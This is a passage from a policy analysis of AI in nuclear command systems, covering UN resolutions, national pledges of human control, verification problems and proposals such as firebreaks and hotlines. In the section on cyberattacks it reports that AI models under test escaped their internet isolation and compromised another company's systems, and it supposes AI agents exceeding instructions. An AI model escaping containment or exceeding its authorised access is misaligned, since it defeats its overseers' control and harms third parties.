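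The disarmament language probably made some governments less willing to support the resolution. It opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and demands human control "pending" that elimination. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence could support human control but be reluctant to vote for the rest. This is an inference, and it would not explain why France and the United Kingdom opposed the text while China, India and Pakistan only abstained. Klare's account gives no reason for those three abstentions.

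Some states without nuclear weapons were also dissatisfied, though for different reasons. Egypt voted yes but regretted that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear powers, who then "elected to turn their back". Switzerland also voted yes, but its delegate complained that the text did not cover what human control requires in the nuclear field and could have covered more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan, which depends on American nuclear protection, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

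The Assembly put AI in nuclear command on its agenda again for autumn 2026, but no vote on a new text had been publicly reported by early December. Another nuclear vote in the First Committee suggests that agreement would have been difficult. On 27 October the committee adopted a Japanese-led disarmament resolution by 150 votes to 7. China, Russia and North Korea voted against it, and the United States and France abstained, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

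Two other UN efforts that autumn dealt with AI but not with nuclear command. In September 128 countries agreed in Geneva on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty (AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)). Such a treaty might cover a conventional drone that hunts mobile nuclear launchers, depending on the definition, which had not yet been published. In November the Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. The draft expressly excludes military uses, according to the Russian technology site CNews.

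### Russia's objection to undefined terms

Russia does not reject human control. In a comment on resolution 79/239, it called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and described several ways of exercising it. But it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law gives them no clear definition. (The Arms Control Association quotes the Russian texts in an unofficial machine translation.)

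The objection has some merit. Suppose a treaty required meaningful human control over missile warning, and a Russian officer approved a computer's attack assessment after looking at it for thirty seconds. Washington could call this a violation and Moscow could deny it, with no agreed test to settle the dispute. The same problem affects the Lima statement and Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement.

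Russia's list of unacceptable terms also includes "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability". Engineers would want to examine these properties before trusting a warning model. Explainability, for example, means that an operator can find out why the model produced a particular output. Without such terms or substitutes, negotiators could require a person to be present but could say little about whether the software gave that person a fair chance of spotting a mistake.

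Russia has voted against all three UN resolutions that might have started talks on defining the term, and the Arms Control Association describes its approach to military AI as generally unilateral. Russia's own promise is also imprecise. In its national report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia said that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by the country's highest leaders. This is hard to apply to Perimeter, which its designers intended for a situation in which those leaders were dead.

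### India and Pakistan

India's promise closely resembles the Lima statement. Its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The promise does not cover the use of AI to warn of attacks or advise decision-makers.

Pakistan has gone further by supporting "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", the kind of phrase that Russia rejects, and urging every nuclear-armed state to endorse the principle. By signing the Seoul blueprint, it also accepted that people should stay involved in the actions that inform such a decision.

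Pakistan would find that second commitment hard to keep if it has only seconds to judge an incoming Indian missile, as its prime minister's adviser claimed. India has made no matching promise about warning, and neither country has made its promise to the other.

### The NPT conference of 2026

The five recognised nuclear powers and the treaty's other members failed to agree on a final document at the review conference that ended on 22 May 2026. It was the third such failure in a row, and it came even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Kimball blames the five for removing every passage that would have committed them to start disarmament negotiations, or even to hold urgent discussions.

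The best evidence of how AI came up comes from the national reports that governments prepared for the conference. The American, Russian and French reports all address human control, but each government describes only its own policy, in its own words. Kimball's account of the final draft mentions no passage on AI, and because the conference failed, nobody had to reconcile the three versions.

American diplomats spent much of the conference criticising China's nuclear build-up. They also claimed to have proposed multilateral talks on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Kimball considers the offer too vague to produce results soon, but AI in nuclear command would fit easily under risk reduction if the talks ever began.

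### The three presidents in Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Before the meeting, Trump said that the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons and the risk of their use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Xi called for every effort to prevent nuclear war and for adherence to the NPT. In the reported remarks, he did not offer to limit China's arsenal.

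The joint declaration reflects Xi's position more than Trump's. According to Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the planned dialogue on nuclear risks will also cover preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but the three countries do not promise to reduce their own arsenals. The rest of the declaration concerns UN reform, petroleum supplies and the International Criminal Court, and AI does not appear in it.

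Trump and Xi apparently discussed AI in Shenzhen without Putin. Frudd (2026) reported for The Epoch Times that Bessent attributed the understanding on military AI to Trump and Xi, who had met separately before Putin joined them. Russia therefore has no known part in it. Analysts told The Straits Times that they expected little from the three-way meeting because the countries disagree so deeply, including on nuclear weapons.

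The planned dialogue could still become the first forum where the three largest nuclear powers discuss AI in their command systems. It would leave out the United Kingdom and France, whose published commitment on such AI covers more of the command chain than Russia's or China's.

### Appeals from outside government and from states without the bomb

In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome. According to Kimball's summary, they asked governments to act now, with help from AI developers and researchers, to avoid recklessly integrating AI into nuclear operations. The appeal has no legal force. It may have had some influence on AI companies, since a speaker from OpenAI joined Kimball and Tong Zhao on a panel on the subject that month.

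States that have renounced nuclear weapons made a similar request at the end of the year. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, legally binds its members, but none of them has nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed countries stayed away from its first review conference. There, 75 states called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons entirely under human control and warned about AI in command systems, the Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported on 5 December.

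### Why China agreed with Washington but not with the others

China has not clearly explained why it accepted the Lima statement after declining the Seoul blueprint two months earlier. Its public statements concern AI and weapons more generally. In 2021 it called at the United Nations for human control of "relevant weapon systems". According to Saalman, it argued in 2024, during talks on conventional autonomous weapons, that deciding which of them are acceptable requires a legal instrument. CNews reported that in September 2026 Chinese diplomats asked the UN Security Council for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, while the American representative rejected global governance of the technology.

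A preference for binding law might explain why China refused the voluntary blueprint, but not why it then accepted a voluntary statement in Lima.

Analysts have offered other explanations, all of them guesses about motives. Before Lima, experts consulted by GZERO Media had noticed that Beijing avoided direct official statements on AI and nuclear weapons, even though it had signalled general support for human control. One obstacle to any agreement on AI, according to Perry World House, is the wish to stay flexible while a technology is new. This would apply to China in particular, because it is still building its early-warning system and may not yet know how much of the work to automate.

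A second possibility is that China cares about who else is signing. A statement by two presidents puts China on an equal footing with the United States, whereas at Seoul it would have been one of more than sixty signatories to a text with Western wording. But China does not avoid all multilateral texts on military AI. It presumably voted for both of the general UN resolutions, since it neither opposed them nor abstained.

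Differences in the scope of the texts fit China's record better. Beijing accepted a promise that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it went along with UN resolutions that contain no rule on nuclear command. It did not support the Seoul blueprint or resolution 80/23, which both cover more of the command chain. Resolution 80/23 also calls on governments to publish how they keep control, which would be a large change for China, which has never disclosed how many warheads it has.

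The breadth of the Seoul proposal does not fully explain China's refusal, because China had also resisted the narrower promise for months before Lima, and outsiders do not know what changed. If breadth is still the main obstacle, private talks with Washington would not remove it, because a US request to extend the Lima promise to warning and advice would cover roughly what China turned down in Seoul.

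## Which limits could be checked, and which would last

Even if Washington and Beijing extended the Lima promise to warning and advice, each would struggle to tell whether the other was keeping it. Verification methods developed around objects that satellites can photograph and inspectors can count, and few of them work on software. Some limits might still hold because a country would gain little by breaking them.

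### Why missiles are easier to check than software

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, shows how governments have checked missiles. Each side declared how many it had and where it kept them, and notified the other when they moved. Each side also monitored the other's bases by satellite. Inspectors could make up to 18 short-notice visits a year, for example to check whether a missile carried the declared number of warheads. Cheating on a useful scale would have meant hiding missiles, launchers and crews for years. Even without a treaty, private researchers can count China's new silos in commercial satellite images.

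A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file of numbers that its owner can copy in minutes, run on servers that look like any others and replace overnight. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting, notes that satellites cannot monitor software. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, but nobody seriously disputes this.

If China let American inspectors into a command centre, they could compute a short digital fingerprint of the installed software. The fingerprint would change if anyone altered a single character, so a match on a later visit would show that this computer held the same software on both days. It would not show what the computer ran in between, or what another one in the next building was running. It also would not show how the software would behave in a real crisis, which even its owner cannot fully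 test.

Inspectors who learned enough to be sure what an NC3 system did would also learn how to defeat it. To confirm that no model can pass on a launch order, they would have to trace which machines connect to which, and that would show them where a cyberattack could get in. They would also have to learn what a warning model counts as an attack to confirm how it treats a doubtful signal, and that would help an enemy keep an attack below the model's threshold. China would probably worry more about this, because its smaller force relies more on secrecy.

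Commercial AI raises a similar difficulty. In *MAD problem*, a May 2026 article on US-Chinese rivalry, Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University points out that data for monitoring AI safety is hard to separate from information that helps develop AI. The article suggests that the two countries could agree on how to test models but keep their results private. If they did the same for nuclear software, each side would be checking its own work, but the shared tests would at least show each military what the other regards as a dangerous failure.

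Rules about hardware and people are easier to check than rules about software, because a mechanical lock takes time to remove and moving a warhead takes trucks and guards. They may also last longer. Lawfare, a website on national security law, warns that measures to reduce AI risk cannot focus on capabilities that will be out of date in a few months. A rule about who may send a launch order would apply to any software, including later systems that a rule about language models might not cover.

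### Six proposals compared

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither the US nor the Chinese government had publicly endorsed the proposals when Reuters reported on them in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, carried by The Straits Times. Su and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and Kimball of the Arms Control Association have made other proposals.

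The table compares six of these ideas. Nobody has published measured reversal times, so the last column gives rough estimates based on what each party would have to change.

| Proposal | What it forbids | What an outsider could observe | What a cheat would gain | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller human-control pledge | Nuclear use without a human decision, as both sides define it | Published policy and reports | Little, unless leaders fear they will be killed first | Minutes to hours |
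| Firebreaks | Any path by which software alone could pass on a launch order | The design, and a demonstration on sample equipment | A few minutes' speed | Days to months for hardware |
| No nuclear warheads on uncrewed platforms | Nuclear-armed drone aircraft and submarines | Vehicles, bases and tests, but warheads only by inspection | Long patrols without a crew | Years for a new design, perhaps weeks for an adapted one |
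| No AI-initiated cyberattack on NC3 | Attacks that no person ordered | An intrusion, but rarely who or what began it | Speed and scale | Minutes |
| Incident hotline | Nothing | Whether the other side answers | Time, if the other side believes a false message | Immediate |
| Longer decision times | Prompt launch, or warheads on missiles in peacetime | Some warhead movements, but not launch plans | More silo missiles that escape an attack | Minutes for plans, hours or days for stored warheads |

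### A fuller pledge, and equipment to back it

Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words for different amounts of automation. Negotiators could borrow from the talks on autonomous conventional weapons. A 2024 UN report, which Su and colleagues summarise, lists what states think a human operator needs, including enough information about the system and the situation, and the ability to exercise judgement and to interrupt or switch off the system.

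The first requirement could mean that, during a missile warning, the duty officer must see the satellite and radar evidence separately. The second would rule out a standing order to retaliate whenever a model reported an attack. A definition this specific would answer the two hardest questions that the Lima statement leaves open.

Neither government could watch whether the other's officers complied. Kimball proposes that military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and that independent auditors check their practices. The auditors would presumably be citizens of the country they audited, with security clearances, because no nuclear power would admit its rival's auditors. The other side would then have to take a summary largely on trust. A government that gave a false summary would still run some risk, because many people would have to keep quiet about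 it.

Some officials from states without nuclear weapons object to pledges of human control because they fear such pledges make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. According to Su and colleagues, this objection led the United States to leave the sentence on nuclear weapons out of its 2023 declaration on military AI. Washington and Beijing could avoid the problem by making the pledge only to each other.

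Firebreaks would build part of the pledge into equipment. Kimball suggests technical talks on these automatic barriers, which would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Pravda.Ru lists some possible components, including physical isolation of launch systems from networks that run analytical AI, data diodes (links that carry information in only one direction), and mechanical locks that need two people with keys.

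A data diode would let intelligence reports into the command centre but let nothing back out, making it hard for an outside program to explore the network. A false warning could still get in, so the most important barrier is between the screen that shows the warning and the transmitter that sends the order. A person must act there, and no cable lets software act instead.

Su and colleagues cite earlier cooperation among nuclear-armed states on permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. Engineers can explain how these links work without revealing the codes. An American team could similarly demonstrate a firebreak to Chinese engineers on sample equipment, and each country could then build its own. The demonstration would not prove that either country had installed a firebreak, or that no other connection bypassed it.

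Each side would have reason to install a firebreak whatever the other did, because it would protect the launch system from foreign hackers, rogue insiders and faulty software. A limit that a military would want anyway needs less checking than one it accepts only as a concession.

Su and colleagues also suggest adapting technology companies' commitment, made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, to shut down a model if its risks became intolerable. A shutdown switch in a nuclear force would become a target, since an enemy who could trigger it might prevent retaliation. Designers could reduce this danger by making the switch turn off only the AI tools and leave the older system running. Crews would then have to keep practising without the tools.

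### Uncrewed platforms and attacks on command networks

Su and colleagues think the heavy use of drones in Ukraine strengthens the case for limiting uncrewed nuclear delivery. Negotiators would first need a definition that left out ordinary missiles. They could ban any uncrewed vehicle that can patrol with a nuclear warhead and return to base. That ban would cover a drone bomber but might miss Russia's Poseidon, which works more like a giant torpedo.

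Another version would ban autonomous systems rather than uncrewed ones. In 2023 members of the US Congress introduced a bill to bar federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. This comes closer to the real worry, since a remotely controlled drone still has a human pilot. But it would be much harder to check, because an observer can see whether an aircraft has a cockpit but not whether software chooses its target.

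Seeing that an aircraft has no cockpit does not show whether it carries nuclear weapons. New START inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear was not a warhead. A ban on nuclear drones could allow similar inspections at drone bases, but China has never allowed them at its nuclear bases. Without inspections, each side would have to look for indirect signs, such as a nuclear storage site beside a drone runway.

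Neither country is publicly known to have put a nuclear warhead on a drone, so a ban adopted now would not require either to dismantle anything. A country that wanted to break the ban with a new design would have to build, test and certify the drone, and other countries might notice the tests. The ban would be much less likely to last if both air forces bought large conventional drones that could carry existing nuclear bombs.

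Less ambitious measures could come first, such as accident reports or a code of conduct for drones near crewed ships and aircraft. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) examined voluntary measures for uncrewed systems and tested them in a tabletop crisis exercise.

A rule on cyberattacks would be much harder to check. Sisson proposes that only people be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would likewise forbid software from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously, and also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare. Both would still permit attacks ordered by an officer.

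If American engineers found a foreign program in a missile-warning computer and traced it to China, they would still not know whether an officer had ordered the intrusion, an AI agent had exceeded its instructions, or a third party had hijacked the agent. China could claim any of these. A ban on all intrusions into NC3 would be easier to judge, because the program's presence would be a violation whoever had started it. But intelligence agencies would resist a ban that stopped them spying on the other side's nuclear forces, and they might not know which shared networks it covered.

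A government could also break either rule by accident. According to Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing in July 2026 had got round the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A promise not to authorise such an attack would not have prevented it. A military would need tight limits on which networks its agents could reach, but those limits are inside the software and hard for outsiders to see.

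Political scientist Joseph Nye argued in 2019, in a passage quoted by Russia Matters, that countries might agree to spare certain civilian targets from cyberattack even if a cyber treaty were unworkable. Nuclear command networks are harder to distinguish from ordinary military targets than hospitals are. The case for sparing these networks depends on a shared fear of accidental nuclear war.

### A hotline and more time

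The hotline is the only one of the six that would not forbid anything. An earlier paper from the same dialogue, Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance*, distinguishes measures that make an AI-powered military crisis less likely from those that limit the harm once a crisis has begun. A hotline would mainly limit the harm.

In Jiang's example, one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious network activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has found out what happened. A message saying that the first action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation could give both sides a reason to wait. He wants a dedicated military line, which would be narrower than the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026.

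Experience with the existing military hotline is discouraging. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States. She attributes this to a rigid hierarchy in which junior officers cannot act until the leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Better equipment would not solve this, because officers would still lack the authority to talk.

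The two sides could agree in advance on a few standard messages that a duty officer may send without asking permission. On a brief form, the officer could state which system was involved, whether anyone had authorised its action and when the next message would come. Regular test messages would make silence easier to interpret, because each side would know that the line had recently worked. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two capitals need a habit of talking before the first emergency.

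A stolen commercial model and a program inside a warning radar would require different experts and very different response times, so the two sides would have to agree on which incidents the line covered. A country could also misuse the line by describing a deliberate intrusion as an accident. Each false message would make the next one less believable, which would discourage routine lying somewhat but would not prevent a single lie on the eve of a war.

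Longer decision times would reduce the pressure to use fast AI. Kimball wants nuclear powers to move away from prompt retaliation and agree that the only purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. The United States could remove launch on warning from its war plans, but China could not observe the change, and planners could restore the option quickly. Storing warheads away from missiles would be easier to observe and take longer to undo.

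China already has a version of this practice. Mount (2024) calls it a costly signal of commitment to no first use, because it made China's nuclear deterrent slower and less likely to survive an attack. Accepting those disadvantages makes the commitment easier to believe than a statement alone. But Mount also notes that, according to the US Department of Defense, China now keeps part of its force at higher readiness.

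China could keep warheads off the missiles in its new silos in exchange for the United States giving up prompt launch of its own missiles. China's concession would be more visible, so it might ask the United States to remove some warheads too. American commanders would resist this because their silos are vulnerable. Satellites could detect the trucks that carry warheads, which would make the rule easy to check. But in a crisis, trucks returning warheads to one side's missiles would be a warning of war, and the other side might hurry to do the same.

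### When cheating would pay

A simple test helps to compare such limits. Let G be what a country gains by cheating, p the chance that the other side detects it, and C the cost of the other side's response, as the country's leaders judge them. They have a reason to keep the limit when:

G < p·C

The numbers in the table are invented and use arbitrary units.

| Invented case | G | p | C | p·C | Does the limit hold? |
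|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch authority in ordinary times | 1 | 5% | 100 | 5 | Yes |
| Launch authority when leaders fear a decapitation strike | 20 | 5% | 100 | 5 | No |
| Tracking mobile missiles | 60 | 10% | 100 | 10 | No |
| Tracking when the other side already assumes the worst | 60 | 10% | 20 | 2 | No |

Leaders have little wish to give software the authority to launch nuclear weapons, because they would lose control of the most important decision they could make and might save only a few minutes. If they would refuse even without an agreement, G is below zero and the limit holds without verification. The Lima statement probably holds for this reason in both countries today.

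The second row shows how such a limit could fail. If Chinese leaders feared decapitation, an automatic launch system would become more valuable to them, but their chance of getting caught would stay the same. Buried command posts and a clear order of succession would then do more than inspectors could to preserve the limit, because these measures would keep G low.

Tracking mobile missiles is the opposite case. In the earlier invented example, better tracking cut the number of surviving launchers from 73 to 19, which might decide a nuclear war. Other countries can see the satellites but not the software that picks launchers out of their images, and programs that find ordinary military trucks would need only modest changes to find launchers. If breaking the limit gained a country 60 and the other side's response took away 100, the chance of detection would have to exceed 60 percent to deter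 cheating.

The other side would also have trouble threatening a strong response. If Beijing expected Washington to track its launchers despite any promise not to, it would build more launchers and decoys anyway. Proof of cheating would then change Chinese policy only a little, so C would be small. A more practical limit on tracking would cover things an observer can see, such as the number of sensors in a narrow sea passage or patrols by loitering weapons near launcher bases. Vaddi doubts that the United States would leave enemy submarines alone, which suggests that even this limit would be hard to negotiate.

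The formula leaves out false accusations. Suppose an honest country has a chance q of facing the same response by mistake. On average it loses q·C by complying and p·C by cheating, so it has a reason to comply only when:

G < (p − q)·C

In the first row of the table, a 4 percent chance of a false accusation would reduce the right-hand side from 5 to 1, no more than the gain from cheating. If q rose to 5 percent, the threat would provide no incentive for honesty. This could be a serious problem for a ban on AI-initiated cyberattacks, because the victim cannot easily distinguish a forbidden attack from one that a person ordered. Shared definitions help by widening the gap between p and q, even if they do not make cheating easier to detect.

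How quickly a government could break a limit matters just as much. If inspectors have a 5 percent chance of finding a violation each year, they have a 40 percent chance over ten years. That is useful against a secret missile force, which takes years to build. But a government that could change its software in an hour could comply for ten years, then cheat just before a war. Any detection would come too late to matter, even with monthly inspections.

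Physical firebreaks and a ban on purpose-built nuclear drones do best on this test, because the gains from breaking them are modest and hardware takes time to change. A ban on AI-initiated cyberattacks and any broad limit on tracking do worst. How well a measure to lengthen decision times does depends on its form, since stored warheads are far better evidence of compliance than a revised war plan.

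### Confidence-building and arms control

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the steps the two governments have agreed on so far are not arms control. They would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of power between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. She thinks it more useful to judge them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate.

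A hotline that leaves both countries free to buy any AI system would fail as a limit, but it would succeed as a confidence-building measure if it prevented one misunderstanding. Bessent has described the aim similarly, as moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

Lonergan looks to the history of confidence-building measures between the United States and the Soviet Union, but warns that today's politics and AI itself both present new problems. She had already considered such measures for cyberspace in *Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018). Several of the Cold War agreements have obvious counterparts in the present proposals.

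The first US-Soviet measures were small steps, such as the line between the White House and the Kremlin, and followed the crises over Berlin and Cuba, according to the Atlantic Council. *Il freno d’emergenza dell’Ia*, an Italian opinion article in Il Giornale, notes that Washington and Moscow signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963 and a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere on 5 August. They kept competing throughout. Both agreements probably resulted from the leaders' fright over Cuba, so their quick succession is weak evidence that a hotline leads to treaties, and the United States and China have not had a nuclear crisis like that.

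Lawfare proposes the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 as another model for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. They also agreed to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. An American–Chinese version could also cover interference by an AI agent. Unlike the 2026 incident channel so far, it would define what each side must report.

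The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for US and Soviet ships and aircraft that met at close range. It did not limit the size of the two navies or their exercises, according to HCSS (2021), a Dutch research institute. Officials from both countries met every year to review the previous year's encounters, which kept the agreement working and gave naval officers practice in talking to each other. Such agreements can take a long time to reach, as informal naval discussions began in 1966, six years before the signing.

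HCSS concludes that a copy of this agreement would not suit cyberspace. One likely reason is that a naval officer can see the other ship and knows whose it is, while a cyber intruder tries to stay unseen. A yearly review of AI incidents might still work for drones, which other crews can observe. For software agents, the two sides would often first dispute whether an incident had happened.

Washington and Moscow also extended an established channel to new subjects. World Politics Review's *Building Confidence in the Cyber Domain* describes how their Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, created in 1988, came to exchange information under more than a dozen agreements. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use it for cyber incidents too. China has no comparable channel with the United States, so negotiators would have to establish the practice of exchanging information as well as agree on what to exchange.

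Chinese writers have drawn their own lessons from the Cold War. In *A Review of U.S.-USSR Confidence-Building Measures During the Cold War*, Ge, an officer and researcher in the People's Liberation Army, recommends using private channels, making roughly equal concessions, and building trust first through cooperation in other areas. Yu (2022), in *US-Soviet Top-Down Trust-Building*, notes that scholars disagree about whether the Cold War is a useful comparison, and that little Chinese research has examined how the trust-building mechanisms worked in practice. Equal concessions are much harder to define for China than they were for the Soviet Union, which was close to nuclear parity with the United States by 1972.

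### The politics of unequal forces

New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House says the main obstacles to an extension were Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up. Inspections had already ended in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, but the treaty's expiry still removed the last legal limit on the two largest arsenals. It also removed a practical example of an arrangement that China might one day have joined.

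American officials want any new agreement to include China, but limits would be hard to set because the American stockpile is about six times the size of China's. An equal limit at China's present level would require the United States to give up more than four-fifths of its warheads, which it would never do while Russia kept its own. An equal limit at the American level would allow China to multiply its arsenal by six. Freezing both arsenals at their present levels would make China's numerical inferiority permanent.

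China has refused to negotiate on these terms. Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, says in *Preventing a US-China Nuclear Arms Race* that around 2021 China's position was that the United States must first make substantial cuts. He says China's own expansion was undermining this argument. Messmer (2026), of the London think tank Chatham House, wrote before the May summit that China had said it would not discuss warhead numbers. The leaders avoided the subject of the arms race when they met that month, according to The Korea Times' *Tactical nukes are a gateway drug to Armageddon* (2026).

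Numerical limits would not cover every weapon. The Korea Times article says that Washington is considering a larger role for short-range nuclear weapons, partly with China in mind, and New START covered only strategic weapons. If both sides in a regional war had dual-capable missiles and AI-assisted targeting, the war could therefore turn nuclear through the use of weapons that no treaty has ever capped.

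Xi's purges may also discourage negotiation. Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* argues that Chinese generals, afraid of seeming disloyal, have become less willing to support politically risky ideas such as arms control. Talks on NC3 would need those officers, because diplomats do not know how the command system works. Outsiders cannot easily confirm this reluctance, but it fits what Freeman describes among officers who receive American calls.

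The United States has also resisted AI rules. Il Giornale reported that Trump rejected global rules at the Shenzhen summit, shortly before he spoke of guardrails with China. China's foreign ministry has an arms-control department that handles AI alongside nuclear weapons and missiles, but no single American agency handles AI as an arms-control subject. Bessent's economic officials would therefore have to find the right American military experts before they could discuss a firebreak.

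Each country also suspects that the other would use a limit to gain an advantage. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has warned that arms-control language could help the United States write its technological lead into international rules. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group that favours strong nuclear forces, argues that American and Chinese goals for the world order are fundamentally opposed and that technological races reflect politics. If it is right, better technical agreements would not remove the reason for competing, but even enemies with opposite goals can want to avoid an unintended war.

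### Why AI may be easier to discuss than warheads

Perry World House thinks agreements on AI in the nuclear domain may have more potential than agreements on other nuclear subjects or on AI elsewhere. It rejects the usual objection that AI changes too fast for diplomats, arguing that militaries absorb AI much more slowly and that their pace is what matters. For example, certification and old equipment delay every change to NC3. An agreement reached now might therefore cover systems that engineers will still be designing years from now.

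It also describes AI's commercial origins as an advantage. Companies and researchers have published many of their testing methods, so negotiators could refer to a public standard without revealing a secret programme. This would help more with the reliability of ordinary models than with that of a warning model trained on secret radar data, because the most important tests of the warning model would themselves be secret.

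Limits on AI also avoid some of the difficulty of unequal arsenals. If both countries promised that software would never be able to pass on a launch order by itself, neither would have to reveal how many warheads it had or give any up. Guerra (2025) calls human control a "modest but significant" way into wider arms-control discussions, and points out that older nuclear treaties limited arsenals, not how governments operated them. The same operational rule can apply to both countries even when their forces are unequal, which is close to what Ge recommends.

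The two countries could begin by discussing their fears instead of making commitments. Messmer suggests that each share its analysis of particular AI systems and explain how they might lead to nuclear escalation, so that the other could correct mistaken assumptions. For example, American officials might say which Chinese early-warning developments worried them, and Chinese officials might describe their fear of satellite tracking. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, argues that widening gaps in perception increasingly drive the nuclear relationship. If he is right, such an exchange could be useful even without a limit to verify. But each side would also learn which of its programmes most frightened the other, and a government seeking leverage might expand them.

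Voluntary measures are easier to adopt in Washington because, as Lawfare notes, they do not need the approval of Congress, whereas a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) argues that the two presidents could agree on steps to prevent accidents without unrealistic restrictions on military technology. But the next president can drop such an agreement without Congress, as happened to the Geneva channel.

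Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's confidence in America's lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. That freedom might shrink if China caught up. Chan also considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. The two views are compatible because talks require few concessions, while a treaty would restrict programmes that both militaries want.

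The dialogue could also succeed while leaving nuclear weapons out. CISS, Tsinghua University's security studies centre, considers the misuse of AI by non-state groups the most promising first subject, starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Both governments fear such groups, and neither would have to discuss its own forces. Supporters can hope that this would build enough trust to discuss harder subjects. But the officials who worked together on bioterrorism would not be the ones who run missile warning, and the militaries would keep installing software before the talks reached nuclear weapons.
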